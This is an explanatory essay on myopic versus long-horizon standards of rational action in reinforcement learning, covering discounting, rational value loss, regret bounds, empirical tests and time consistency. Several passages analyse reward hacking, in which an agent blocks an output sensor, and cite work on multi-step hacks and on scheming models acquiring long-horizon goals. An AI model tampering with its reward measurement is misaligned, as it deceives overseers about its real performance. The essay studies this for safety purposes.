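# Short-sighted and far-sighted standards of rational action in reinforcement learning, and what they mean for safety

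## Rewards, horizons and two ways to judge an action

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by acting in an environment, which may be a board game, a simulated factory or a conversation with a user. After each action the agent receives a number, called the reward, and training adjusts the agent to get more reward. Engineers have applied the method to games and robots and, more recently, to language models.

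An action that brings no reward now may increase the reward from every later action, and one that brings a large reward now may reduce later rewards. An action can therefore be called rational by two natural standards, one that counts only its immediate reward and one that counts everything it leads to. The choice of standard affects performance, since an agent that ignores the future will miss any reward that requires preparation. It also affects safety, because preparation can include things that no designer wants, such as tampering with the instrument that measures the agent's output.

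### The basic quantities

Reinforcement learning is usually modeled as a Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state s, the agent takes an action a and receives a reward r, and the environment moves to a new state s′. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, π, where π(a | s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s.

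Many tasks break up into episodes. An episode is a run that ends when the system reaches a terminal state, after which a new run can start from a fresh initial state (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). Examples include a game of chess and an exchange with a chatbot, whose length varies with what both sides write.

The return from step t onwards is the sum of the rewards still to come, with each step of delay shrinking a reward's weight by the discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1:

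Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ keeps the sum of discounted rewards finite in a task that never ends, provided that γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded. It also gives more weight to earlier rewards. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. Murphy describes γ as a chance of survival. The agent behaves as if the interaction had a probability of 1 − γ of ending at each step, so its expected lifetime is about 1/(1 − γ) steps. For a controller that acts ten times a second, a γ of 0.95 gives an expected lifetime of two seconds. At γ = 0, the agent considers only the next reward and is "completely myopic".

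Rewards and state changes are often random, so comparisons use expected values, for which E is the usual symbol. The value of a state is the return to expect from it under a given policy, and the action value, Q, fixes the first action as well:

Vπ(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s]

Qπ(s, a) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a]

Since the return at one step equals the reward at that step plus γ times the return at the next, the values at neighbouring steps depend on each other in the same way. This is the Bellman equation, in which r(s, a) is the expected reward for the action:

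Qπ(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[Vπ(s′)]

If the agent follows the best possible policy after the action, the values are V* and Q*, and the equation becomes

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[maxₐ′ Q*(s′, a′)]

In a task with a fixed number of steps, the values also depend on how many steps remain. No reward comes after the last step, so one can calculate the values backwards from there.

A short-sighted agent picks the action with the highest r(s, a), while a far-sighted agent picks the action with the highest Q*(s, a), which equals r(s, a) + γE[V*(s′)]. The rules differ only in the second term, so they choose the same action if that term is the same for every available action.

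There is a class of problems, contextual bandits, in which this always happens, because the agent's actions have no influence on which states come up. Murphy's example is a system that picks an advertisement for whatever web page a visitor is looking at. If the choice of advertisement does not affect which page comes next, the one with the best chance of a click now is also the best choice in the long run. (This assumes that the system already knows the click rates. If it is still learning them, showing an unfamiliar advertisement is an investment in later clicks, and the future matters again.)

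### Work or prepare

A small example shows what happens when actions do influence the future. A machine runs for five steps and has two actions. "Work" pays 1. "Prepare" pays 0, but after one preparation every later "work" pays 2, and preparing again adds nothing. Without discounting, the totals are these:

| Steps counted | Work every time | Prepare once, then work | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
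| 1 | 1 | 0 | Work |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | Either |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | Prepare |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | Prepare |
| 5 | 5 | 8 | Prepare |

Over n steps, working throughout earns n and preparing first earns 2(n − 1), which is more when n is greater than 2. Delaying preparation does not help, since working once before preparing earns 7 over the five steps, one less than preparing first.

The agent that counts only one step of reward never prepares. At each step it compares a reward of 1 for working with 0 for preparing, so it works all five times and earns 5, when it could have earned 8.

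If the task has no end, the discount factor γ replaces the cut-off. Working for ever is worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), while preparing once and then working for ever is worth 2γ/(1 − γ), so preparing is better when γ is above 1/2. The survival reading of γ helps explain this threshold, since a γ of 1/2 means an expected lifetime of two steps, and an undiscounted agent with two steps is indifferent between the two options. An agent that discounts and also has only five steps needs a slightly higher γ, about 0.52, because it has fewer higher-reward steps to make up for the one spent preparing.

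The table is the same whether "prepare" means sharpening a tool, so that the machine actually produces twice as much per step, or blocking the sensor that counts output, so that the counter registers two items for every one the machine makes. An agent that counts three or more steps would do either for the same reason, and an agent that counts only one step would do neither. No value of γ makes the agent sharpen the tool but not block the sensor, because its calculation includes only the size and timing of the rewards. Shortening the horizon enough to prevent the tampering therefore also removes the agent's reason to do useful preparation.

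Blocking the sensor is a case of reward hacking, meaning that the agent earns a high reward in a way its designer would reject. It is multi-step reward hacking as *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines it, because at least two of the steps were needed together for the high return. The block earns nothing until the machine works behind it. The paper's experiments include a toy world in which an agent learns to obstruct a camera once its horizon is long enough. A short horizon does not prevent a hack that is rewarded immediately. If blocking the sensor itself registered as three items of output, the one-step agent would block it too.

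### Four questions behind "myopic" and "long-term"

Writers on AI safety use "myopic" for several different properties, and *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a 2023 post about language models, opens with the complaint that the word is ambiguous. "Long-term" is also ambiguous. The two words cover at least four different questions, and answering one tells us very little about the others.

The number of steps an agent counts means little until the size of a step is defined. Farquhar and colleagues end a step at a reward, or at a response from the environment to which the agent could react. A step can therefore be as small as one move on a grid or as large as writing a whole computer program. Suppose the designer of the work-or-prepare machine bundles three moves into one action. Then "prepare, work, work" earns a reward of 4 and "work, work, work" earns 3, so an agent that counts a single step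 will prepare, with the consequences that has for the sensor.

The term "long-term" is similarly loose. In most training the return stops at the end of the episode, so a "long-term" agent counts only the rewards left in that episode. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an earlier post on the same theme, describes a test for longer horizons, using a button that gives +1 reward in the current episode and −10 in the next. An agent that maximises the return of each episode separately has reason to press it, even if an episode lasts a million steps, while an agent that adds up the rewards of both episodes has reason not to.

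Whether a standard judges a single action or a whole policy is a separate question from how far ahead it looks. A standard can judge a single action by its long-term effects, as Q* does when it assigns a number to one action at one moment that includes all the reward that can follow. *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Qian, Storkey and He, 2026) describes its measure of rational action as "local and immediate", although the measure is built on Q*. A standard can also judge a whole policy over a short stretch, as when "always work" and "prepare, then work" score equally over two steps.

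An action and the policy that chose it can also receive opposite judgments within a single run. For example, an agent that prepares at all five steps chooses the right first action, because Q* at that step is 8 for preparing and 7 for working. But its policy earns 0, the worst possible result.

That mismatch arises because Q* assumes the best behaviour after the action, and this agent did not behave that way. Every action value depends on an assumption about later behaviour, and changing that assumption can change which action scores higher, even if the horizon stays the same. Suppose that after the first step the machine tosses a fair coin each time to decide between working and preparing. Preparing first is now worth 4, since each of the four remaining steps yields 2 half of the time. Working first is worth 1 plus the expected reward from four coin-toss steps with an unprepared start, which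 is 3.0625 by the Bellman equation, for a total of 4.0625. Working first is therefore slightly better, even with all five steps counted in full, because preparation is worth much less if the agent cannot be relied on to use it. So anyone who scores an action by its future has to specify which later behaviour they assume: the best possible, the agent's actual behaviour, or that of someone else who takes over.

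A short horizon may be a property of the training objective or of the trained agent's reasoning. *Open Problems with Myopia* calls the first myopic training and the second myopic cognition. It uses "reward" for what the training environment gives the agent and "utility" for what the agent is internally trying to maximise. Reward and utility can differ even where time plays no part. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) recalls a well-known agent that received reward for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right.

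The same thing could happen with time. In the report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines training a model to collect as many gold coins as possible within ten minutes. The model might learn that goal, or it might learn to maximise gold coins over all time, since both can score equally well in the ten minutes that training measures. Nothing that happens after those ten minutes influences an update, so training applies no direct pressure towards or against the longer goal.

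Carlsmith also warns against inferring the training horizon from what the designer calls an episode. The "intuitive episode" is the natural-seeming unit the designer has chosen, such as one game or one conversation. The "incentivized episode" is the span over which training actually penalises a model for failing to optimise. The two often coincide, but one has to check. Language models, for example, learn by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one), but their training horizon is longer than one token. In a transformer, the standard architecture for such models, later predictions draw on the computation done at earlier tokens, and training adjusts that earlier computation to be useful to them. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* points out that a model can therefore give up some accuracy on the next token to improve accuracy on later ones.

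That post further divides the model's side of the matter into whether a model thinks about the future, whether it values the future, and whether it considers the effects of its own outputs. A model predicting the next move in a recorded chess game benefits from working out the opponent's possible replies several moves deep, even if its score depends only on the next move. It then thinks ahead without valuing anything beyond the present prediction. A model can also value accuracy over an entire text without choosing an easy word now to make the rest easier to predict, because in training on existing text, its outputs don't change what comes next.

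## Measuring rationality one action at a time

To score a single action, one needs something to compare it with. Qian and colleagues, who presented their work at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, compare it with the best action that was available. They call an action perfectly rational if it has the highest Q* in the agent's current state, using the true Q* of the environment in which the agent is deployed. The rational value loss of an action is the amount by which its Q* falls short of that maximum:

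loss(s, a) = maxₐ′ Q*(s, a′) − Q*(s, a) = V*(s) − Q*(s, a)

A loss is never negative. The expected rational value risk measures the loss of a whole policy. It is the average loss at each step, taken over the states that the policy reaches in deployment, summed over the H steps of an episode.

Their "local and immediate" perspective judges each action separately, at the time the agent takes it. They say an agent can be rational in this sense without anticipating the future, and they leave a "global and long-term" perspective out of scope. The measure still counts later rewards because it is based on Q*, so it is less short-sighted than it sounds.

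In the golf example from *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, every stroke earns a reward of −1 until the ball is in the hole. A standard that counts only the next reward therefore rates a putter and a driver equally. Q* distinguishes between them because it also counts later rewards. From the tee, the driver has a Q* of −3, because two drives and a putt will finish the hole, while a player who only ever putts needs six strokes. The chapter also explains that, in general, an agent acts optimally over the long run if it looks one step ahead and uses V* to value the state that step leads to.

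The standard judges actions one at a time, but the right action is still the one a perfect planner would take. The agent doesn't have to plan to score well, since a program that looks up the right action in a table has the same losses as one that works it out. An agent that takes a wrong action because of misleading evidence still has a positive loss, even if the action was sensible given that evidence, because the comparison uses the true Q* and not the agent's beliefs. Qian and colleagues defend using the true Q* by arguing that the training of modern systems is too large and opaque for anyone to establish what a model could have known, and that its behaviour is what matters to the people who deal with it.

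### How the losses add up

The expected losses over a run add up to the policy's total shortfall from the best possible return. The derivation takes two steps, assuming for simplicity a fixed-length episode without discounting.

First, the Bellman equation gives the Q* of the action taken at step h as its reward plus the expected V* of the next state. Substituting this into the definition of the loss gives

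lossₕ = V*(sₕ) − r(sₕ, aₕ) − E[V*(sₕ₊₁)]

Second, add this up over all the steps, averaging over the runs that the policy produces. The term V*(s₂) is subtracted at step 1 and added at step 2, so it cancels. The same happens to every later V*, until the one after the last step, which is zero because no reward remains. What is left is the V* of the first state minus all the rewards:

E[loss₁ + loss₂ + …] = V*(s₁) − E[r₁ + r₂ + …] = V*(s₁) − Vπ(s₁)

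In the five-step machine from the previous section, the policy of always working gives these numbers:

| Steps left | Best total still available (V*) | Total if the agent works now (Q*) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The losses add up to 3, the difference between the 8 the machine could have earned and the 5 it earned. The agent that prepares at every step has losses of 0, 2, 2, 2 and 2, which add up to 8, all it could have earned.

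Each loss falls on the step where the agent's action lowers the total reward it can still earn, which may be well before the step where the reward is missing. The best policy earns 0, 2, 2, 2, 2 and the agent that always works earns 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, so comparing rewards step by step puts that agent ahead at the first step and behind at the last four. But its losses fall on the first three steps, when preparing could still raise its total reward. In the last two steps it is too late for that, and working is the best the agent can do.

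If the loss were defined with the immediate reward instead of Q*, the agent that always works would have zero loss at every step, and its losses would no longer add up to the shortfall.

This result is a case of the performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford proved by the same cancellation in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002). Their version allows discounting, which weights the loss after t steps by γᵗ. *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) lists the 2002 version among the first statements of the lemma and notes that versions for fixed-length episodes now appear throughout the literature. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) interprets the lemma as a form of credit assignment, which traces a difference in total return back to single actions.

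### Regret and advantage

Qian and colleagues present their work as the first mathematical framework for measuring the rationality of reinforcement learning agents, but its central quantity, the rational value loss, was already in use. Zhang, Zheng and Xue (2025), in *Q-Learning with Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Regret*, call it the "suboptimality gap" of an action and define it as V* minus Q*. They use it to study regret, the total amount by which a learner falls short of the optimum over all its training episodes. They show that any learning algorithm's expected regret is the sum, over all states, actions and steps, of each action's gap multiplied by the expected number of times the learner takes that action. A fixed policy's expected rational value risk is therefore its expected regret per episode in deployment. Qian and colleagues add the comparison between deployment and training.

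*Non-Asymptotic Gap-Dependent Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs* (Simchowitz and Jamieson, 2019) constructs problems in which a learner has to try an inferior action a number of times proportional to 1/loss² before it can tell that the action is inferior. Each try incurs the loss once, so the total loss is proportional to 1/loss. In these problems, halving the loss per mistake doubles the total loss incurred while learning to avoid it.

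The advantage function is another local score, and many training methods use it. It is defined as

Aπ(s, a) = Qπ(s, a) − Vπ(s)

and differs from the loss in two ways. It compares an action with the average of what the policy would have done in that state, where the loss compares it with the best action. It also assumes that the agent's own policy takes over afterwards, where the loss assumes the best possible policy. If the agent's policy is already optimal, the advantage is just the loss with its sign reversed, and *Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Bounds for Tabular MDPs via Adaptive Multi-Step Bootstrap* (2021) treats the gap and the advantage as the same thing.

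For an imperfect agent, the assumption about later behaviour matters. On the machine that tosses a coin at every step after the first, working first has a loss of 1 and preparing first has a loss of 0, yet working first earns slightly more. Replacing the first action with the perfectly rational one removes a loss of 1 but adds 1.0625 to later losses, because a wasted step loses more reward on a prepared machine. The advantage function is calculated with the coin-tossing included, so it is correctly higher for working first.

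So the sum of the losses measures how far a policy is from the optimum, but reducing the loss at one step doesn't always bring the policy closer. This makes the sum an awkward measure of rationality to use for improving an agent a little at a time.

The advantage function has its own problem, which Kakade and Langford call a measure mismatch. The lemma can also express the shortfall as a sum of the agent's advantages, but only along the optimal policy's path. For the agent that always works, preparing first has an advantage of 3, since it would raise the total from 5 to 8, and the optimal policy's remaining steps have an advantage of 0, so the sum is again 3. But an agent usually knows only the states it visits itself, and small advantages there do not guarantee small ones on the optimal path.

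Their example is a chain of states in which two actions lead away from the goal and one leads towards it. With 50 states, an agent that acts at random needs about 10¹⁵ steps to reach the goal, and until then any sensible estimate of the policy gradient is zero. Q* would assign a positive loss to each step away from the goal from the beginning, provided that delay lowers the return, but calculating Q* requires already knowing where the goal is.

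### From training to deployment

Nobody can calculate a policy's expected risk without knowing the environment where it will be deployed. Qian and colleagues therefore define an empirical rational value risk based on the training environment. They take the states the agent visited in its T training episodes and use the training environment's Q* to calculate the loss from the action the evaluated policy would take in each state. They then total the losses in each episode and average the totals over the T episodes.

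The empirical version no longer equals a shortfall. The terms in the derivation cancel because each state results from the action scored at the previous step. In the empirical version, the scored actions are those of the current policy, but the states result from the actions of earlier policies.

Suppose that the final policy for the five-step machine always works, but that in half of the training episodes an earlier policy prepared first. In those episodes the final policy has losses of 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, since working is the right choice on a prepared machine. In the other half it has its usual total of 3. The empirical risk is therefore 2, although the policy falls short by 3 and nothing about the environment has changed. (If one scored the actions that the agent actually took in each episode, the identity would hold again, and the average would be the regret per training episode.)

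The rational risk gap is the absolute difference between the expected and the empirical risk. A small gap means that the losses measured in training are a good guide to the losses in deployment, however large those losses are. The paper takes a smaller gap to mean better rationality, which doesn't follow. For example, a policy that always works, evaluated on its own states in an unchanged environment, has an expected and an empirical risk of 3. Its gap is zero, but it still loses three of the eight units it could have earned.

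The gap has two sources. The extrinsic part comes from differences between the two environments, and the intrinsic part from estimating the policy's losses with a limited number of episodes and with states that earlier policies produced. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, and under several assumptions, the gap is no larger than the sum of five terms:

| Term | What it allows for | Does it vanish as T grows? |
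|---|---|---|
| 2LₛH × distance between starting states | Deployment starts from different states | No |
| 2H²Lₛ(Lₚ + 1) × distance between transitions | Actions have different effects in deployment | No |
| 2LπH√(2 log n) | Earlier policies produced the training states | No |
| 4 × complexity, summed over steps | The value functions may fit chance patterns | Not guaranteed |
| 6H²√(log(4H/δ)/2T) | The number of episodes is limited | Yes |

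The distances in the first two rows are Wasserstein distances, which measure the average distance probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Lₛ limits how quickly values change between nearby states, and Lₚ limits how much a change in the transitions can shift the distribution of states per step. The second term grows with the square of H because the agent drifts further from its training states with every step, and the changed transitions also alter the value of everything still to come.

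The complexity in the fourth row is the empirical Rademacher complexity. It measures how closely the best-matching value function in the allowed class can fit labels of +1 or −1 assigned at random to the visited states. A class that can fit random labels can also fit accidents of the training data. Regularisation, which restricts or penalises complicated functions, should therefore reduce this term. The last row is ordinary sampling error.

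The third term covers the drift from the agent's early policies to its final one. In it, n is the number of actions and Lπ limits how much a change of policy can alter the average value of the states reached. The term doesn't contain T, so it remains after unlimited training, even if deployment is identical to training. The proof starts from a uniformly random policy, bounds how far the final policy can be from it, and adds the total length of all the updates in between.

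The result is looser than it needs to be. The total variation distance between two policies can never exceed 1, but the proof bounds it by √(2 log n), which is already 1.18 for two actions. Replacing √(2 log n) with 1 would give a smaller term for any number of actions. The dependence on n therefore comes from the method of proof and doesn't show that agents with more actions have a larger gap.

The proof also assumes that the policy changes very little from one episode to the next. In every state, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between consecutive policies must be at most 4 log n/T², which is about 0.0000002 with four actions and 5,000 episodes. An agent that nearly always takes the action it currently ranks highest will exceed this limit whenever that action changes in even one state.

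The theorem's numbers are also too large to serve as a guarantee. The theory assumes rewards between 0 and 1, so a policy in a five-step task can fall short by at most 5. With 5,000 episodes and δ at 0.05, the sampling term alone is about 3.7. In a 200-step task, that term takes about seven million episodes to fall to 200, the largest possible shortfall. The theorem is more useful for identifying factors that might matter than for predicting how much they matter.

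### Taxi and Cliff Walking

Qian and colleagues tested three of these predictions: that regularisation shrinks the gap, that varying the training environment also shrinks it, and that a greater difference between training and deployment widens it. They used two standard tasks, both small enough to calculate Q* exactly by working backwards from the last step. In Taxi, which has 500 states, the agent drives around a grid, picks up a passenger at one of four landmarks and delivers them to another. In Cliff Walking, which has 48 states, the agent crosses a grid to reach a goal and loses 100 points if it falls off a cliff.

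The learner was a Deep Q-Network (DQN), a neural network that estimates action values, and it almost always took the action with the highest estimate. To make the environments differ, some of the agent's actions were replaced with random ones during training, but none were in deployment. In the tests of regularisation, 10% of training actions were replaced. Each setting was run with five random seeds, for 5,000 episodes per run.

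One form of regularisation, called ℓ₂, penalises large weights in the network. The results for five strengths of the penalty were as follows, with the spread over runs after the ± sign:

| Strength | Gap, Taxi | Average reward, Taxi | Gap, Cliff Walking | Average reward, Cliff Walking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.34 ± 22.91 | −42.84 | 206.67 ± 26.50 | −96.34 |
| 10⁻³ | 15.07 ± 5.71 | −16.16 | 150.13 ± 18.08 | −43.24 |
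| 10⁻⁴ | 17.24 ± 5.66 | −18.08 | 204.48 ± 24.52 | −41.86 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 26.95 ± 25.04 | −13.54 | 167.81 ± 12.83 | −41.74 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 19.31 ± 6.79 | −15.02 | 206.66 ± 46.32 | −41.84 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 16.16 ± 5.55 | −22.18 | 162.72 ± 16.84 | −41.18 |

The strongest penalty, 10⁻³, gave the smallest gap in both tasks, reducing it from 35.34 to 15.07 in Taxi and from 206.67 to 150.13 in Cliff Walking. If the spreads are standard deviations, as they are in the paper's plots, the difference is about 1.9 standard errors in Taxi and 3.9 in Cliff Walking. The Cliff Walking result is fairly convincing, but the Taxi result is weak, particularly since this penalty was the best of five strengths tried.

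The results across penalty strengths fit the theory less well. If the penalty worked by limiting complexity, its effect should fade as it gets weaker. But in Taxi, the weakest penalty did almost as well as one ten thousand times stronger. In Cliff Walking, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶ left the gap nearly unchanged, while 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁷ reduced it by about a fifth. With five runs per setting, much of this variation could be due to chance. The reported results also do not include measurements of complexity, so they cannot show that it fell.

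In Cliff Walking, rewards rose from −96 to between −41 and −44 at every strength, including the two that left the gap unchanged, so an agent can become much better at the task while its gap stays the same. Across the settings in the table, the correlation between gap and reward ranged from −0.32 to −0.56. The paper calls this strong, but differences in the gap accounted for between 10% and 31% of the variation in reward.

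Two other forms of regularisation had mixed success. Layer normalisation did better in Taxi and weight normalisation in Cliff Walking. Varying the training environment reduced the gap in both tasks. The gap widened as the share of random actions in training rose from 0% to 70%, making training less like deployment. This last result is the clearest support for the theory, although most people would have predicted it without the theory.

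An appendix repeats the tests with the expected risk averaged over the states that the optimal policy would visit, and the published code offers both versions. The choice matters because the losses add up to the shortfall only on the path of the policy being tested. On the optimal path of the five-step machine, the agent that always works has a total loss of 1, but its true shortfall is 3. With this version, the appendix reports a negative correlation between the gap and the difference in environments, which is the reverse of the main result, yet it describes the two results as consistent. Either that sentence contains an error or the finding depends on which states are used.

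The appendix also describes how the gap is small early in Cliff Walking training because the agent performs so badly. It falls off the cliff almost at once, which ends the episode before many losses can accumulate. The gap then grows as the agent learns to stay on the grid without finding the goal, and shrinks when it starts to reach the goal. Episode length could therefore also explain part of the effect of regularisation, if the regularised agents reached the goal sooner.

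### Unknown optima and wrong rewards

The tests required the exact Q*, which is generally infeasible to calculate outside such small tasks. The paper also offers a version that uses the agent's learned values instead. If those values are never off by more than ε, the bound on the gap grows by 2Hε.

This substitute is uninformative for many agents. An agent that always picks the action with the highest learned value scores zero by that measure, however wrong the values are. For example, the agent that always works would be perfectly rational by its own estimates if it had learned that preparation is useless. Judging the rationality of such agents therefore depends entirely on ε, and finding ε requires Q*.

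*In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (Qian and He, 2026) uses a different stand-in for the rational action. Qian and He count a language model's whole answer as one action. They sample many answers to each question, usually 64, treat the best as the rational one, and measure how far the average answer falls short of it. They do this to separate two failures that evaluations often mix, which are learning the wrong values and failing to produce the best answer by the values the model has. On the MATH set of mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one correct answer to 94.9% of the questions, but only 47.0% of its answers were correct, a shortfall of 47.9 percentage points.

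The best of a model's samples may still be poor, so a weak model can have a small shortfall. On MathArena, a harder set, Llama-3.1-8B produced at least one correct sample for 11.7% of the problems and was right 0.3% of the time, so its shortfall was only 0.114. The larger Qwen2.5-72B produced at least one correct sample for 50.0% and was right 18.3% of the time, for a shortfall of 0.317, which makes the better model nearly three times as irrational by this measure. Qian and He make the comparison fairer by separately reporting the share of problems with no correct sample, and they note that more sampling cannot help where a model has no chance of producing a good answer. Tests that score every step a language-model agent takes have a related problem, since the scores need not track Q*.

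Even when Q* is known exactly, it is a good standard only if the reward it is computed from is good. If "prepare" means blocking the sensor, the registered rewards are the same as before, and so are the losses. The agent that blocks the sensor and then works has a loss of zero at every step, while the honest agent that works throughout has losses of 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0.

This holds for any reward hack that achieves the highest return available. Its losses sum to zero and none can be negative, so each must be zero. Someone who checked each action for irrationality would find no mistakes in the hack and three in the honest run. A hack that earned less than the highest return would show some loss, but it could still look better than the honest run. For example, working once before blocking the sensor earns a registered return of 7, for a total loss of 1.

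Qian and colleagues do consider rewards that differ between training and deployment. If they differ by at most φ for any action in any state, the bound on the gap grows by H(H + 1)φ. This bound is too loose to help with the blocked sensor. After the rewards are rescaled so that the highest is 1, the false count adds 0.5 to the reward for a step. The extra term is then 5 × 6 × 0.5 = 15, but no policy in this task can fall short by more than 5.

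The same measure does detect the tampering when the reward correctly counts only real output. Working throughout then earns 5, and blocking the sensor first earns 4. The only loss, of 1, occurs at the step where the agent blocks the sensor, and an agent that works throughout has no loss at any step.

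## How much the future should count

The same action can be rational or irrational depending on the discount factor. In the example of a work-or-prepare machine that never stops, working on the unprepared machine has a rational value loss of 0 at γ = 0.4, because working is the best action, but a loss of 0.2 at γ = 0.6. Qian and colleagues take the horizon as given, so their measure cannot determine which verdict is right.

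The best-known principle for choosing between ways of discounting is time consistency. It settles how weights should fall with delay, but not how fast.

### Plans that reverse

A plan is time-consistent if the agent that judged it best at the start still judges it best when the time comes to carry it out. Exponential discounting, with weights of γ to the power of the delay, has this property. Hyperbolic discounting, which psychologists often use to describe human choices, does not. In its simplest form a reward's weight is 1/(1 + delay). The table compares the two for an agent that can have 10 at one step or 15 at the next:

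| Reward | Value with weight 1/(1 + delay) | Value with γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 now | 10 | 10 |
| 15 after one step | 7.5 | 12 |
| 10 after five steps | 1.67 | 3.28 |
| 15 after six steps | 2.14 | 3.93 |

From five steps away, the hyperbolic agent plans to wait for the reward of 15, but when the reward of 10 becomes available immediately, it takes the 10, even though nothing has changed except the time. With γ = 0.8, the later reward is worth 1.2 times the earlier one from any distance, so an agent that discounts exponentially still waits.

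The reversal happens because each later step of delay reduces a hyperbolic weight by a smaller fraction. The weight falls by half between delays of 0 and 1, but only by a seventh between delays of 5 and 6. Waiting for the reward of 15 is worthwhile if the weight falls by less than a third.

The economist Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, studied a person who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over time and may revise the plan at any moment. Strotz proved that the person will always confirm the original plan only if the weight given to future dates falls at a constant rate the further away they are (exponential discounting). The importance of 1958 relative to 1957 is then the same whether the person judges it in 1956 or in 1957.

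An agent that discounts future rewards at any constant rate is time-consistent. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, state this result for every discount factor γ from 0 to 1, inclusive. Even an agent with γ = 0 is time-consistent, since rewards beyond the next one never affect its choices. We therefore cannot use time consistency to choose between a short-sighted and a far-sighted standard.

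Strotz's result applies to weights that depend on delay alone. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, allow the agent to have a different set of weights at every age. They write dₜᵏ for the weight that the agent gives, at age k, to a reward at time t. The agent is time-consistent in every environment exactly when, for each age k, there is a constant αₖ such that

dₜᵏ = αₖdₜ¹ for all t ≥ k

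For an agent to keep to its plans, ageing may rescale all the remaining weights together but must not change their ratios. Suppose a young agent is indifferent between two rewards at different future dates. If the ratio of the weights on those dates has changed by the time it chooses, a slight adjustment to one reward is enough to make the older agent reject what the young agent planned.

An agent can satisfy this condition and still become more patient with age. Suppose it gives a weight of 1/(1 + t) to a reward at time t, measured from its own start, and never changes those weights. At the start, it prefers a reward of 10 now to 15 at the next step. At age five, it waits for the 15, as it had planned from the start, because the later reward's weight of 1/7 is six-sevenths of the earlier reward's weight of 1/6. The agent in the table uses the same formula but reverses its plan because it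 measures t from the current step.

An agent can have a good reason to hold such weights. On Murphy's survival reading, a constant γ suits an agent that faces a known, constant chance of the task ending. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, consider an agent that knows the chance is constant but not how large it is. Each step it survives is evidence that the chance is small, so it should discount the next step less. For one standard family of initial beliefs, the probability of surviving to time t is 1/(1 + t/β)^α, which is 1/(1 + t) when α and β are both 1. An agent that updates this probability as it survives keeps the ratios between its weights on future times fixed and does not reverse its plans.

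A fixed end date is also time-consistent. On the five-step machine, the agent counts all the remaining rewards equally, and its horizon shrinks from five steps to one as the run goes on. A horizon that moves forward with the agent can make it put off collecting a reward forever. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, the agent may stop at any step n and collect n/(n + 1), which is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second and 3/4 at the third. If the agent always counts only the present step and the next one, it waits at every step because the next reward is larger, so it never collects anything.

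An agent with γ = 0.8 stops at the second step, and one with γ = 0.9 stops at the third. Even an agent that counts only the present step does better than the two-step agent, because it takes the reward of 1/2 immediately. Looking only a little further ahead can make an agent worse off if the limit moves forward with each step.

Many game-playing programs search to a fixed depth and so have a moving horizon of this kind. Lattimore and Hutter think serious inconsistency is rare in these programs, presumably because most strategic games do not reward endless postponement. They also prove that nearly consistent weights cause little loss, so cutting off an exponentially discounted sum is fairly harmless if the cut comes late enough.

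### Agents that foresee their own reversals

Skalse and Abate describe three ways to act on inconsistent preferences, using a gym membership as the example. Buying the membership gives a reward of −1, exercising at the next step gives −16, and the benefit one step later is 30. With hyperbolic weights, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the start. Once the agent has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so it prefers to go home.

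A naive agent recalculates at each step without foreseeing the change, so it buys the membership, then goes home, and gets −1. A resolute agent sticks to the original plan and gets 1. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would go home, so it never buys the membership and gets 0. Under exponential discounting, all three ways of acting are equivalent to ordinary optimality.

Strotz had already proposed two strategies for a person who foresees the problem, one of which is to commit in advance, even if that means giving something up. Strotz chose to receive a nine-month salary over twelve months, despite the lost interest. In the gym example, a sophisticated agent would accept a loss of up to 1 at the start in exchange for a device that forced it to exercise.

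Commitment works less well when the future is uncertain, as Strotz recognised. Lesmana and Pun (2021), in *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems*, raise the same concern about learning agents, since events in a random environment may differ from what the agent expected when it made its plan. Committed plans are also hard to compute, because the usual backward calculation assumes that the rest of a best plan is still the best plan from that point on, which is false for an agent with inconsistent preferences.

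Strotz's other strategy is to choose the best plan among those that the agent will actually follow. Lattimore and Hutter treat this as a game with one player for each time step. Each player chooses the action for its own step and values the whole sequence of rewards using the agent's discount weights at that step. A policy is a subgame perfect equilibrium if no player, in any situation that could arise, would gain by being the only one to depart from it. At least one such equilibrium exists under their assumptions, but there may be several, with different rewards.

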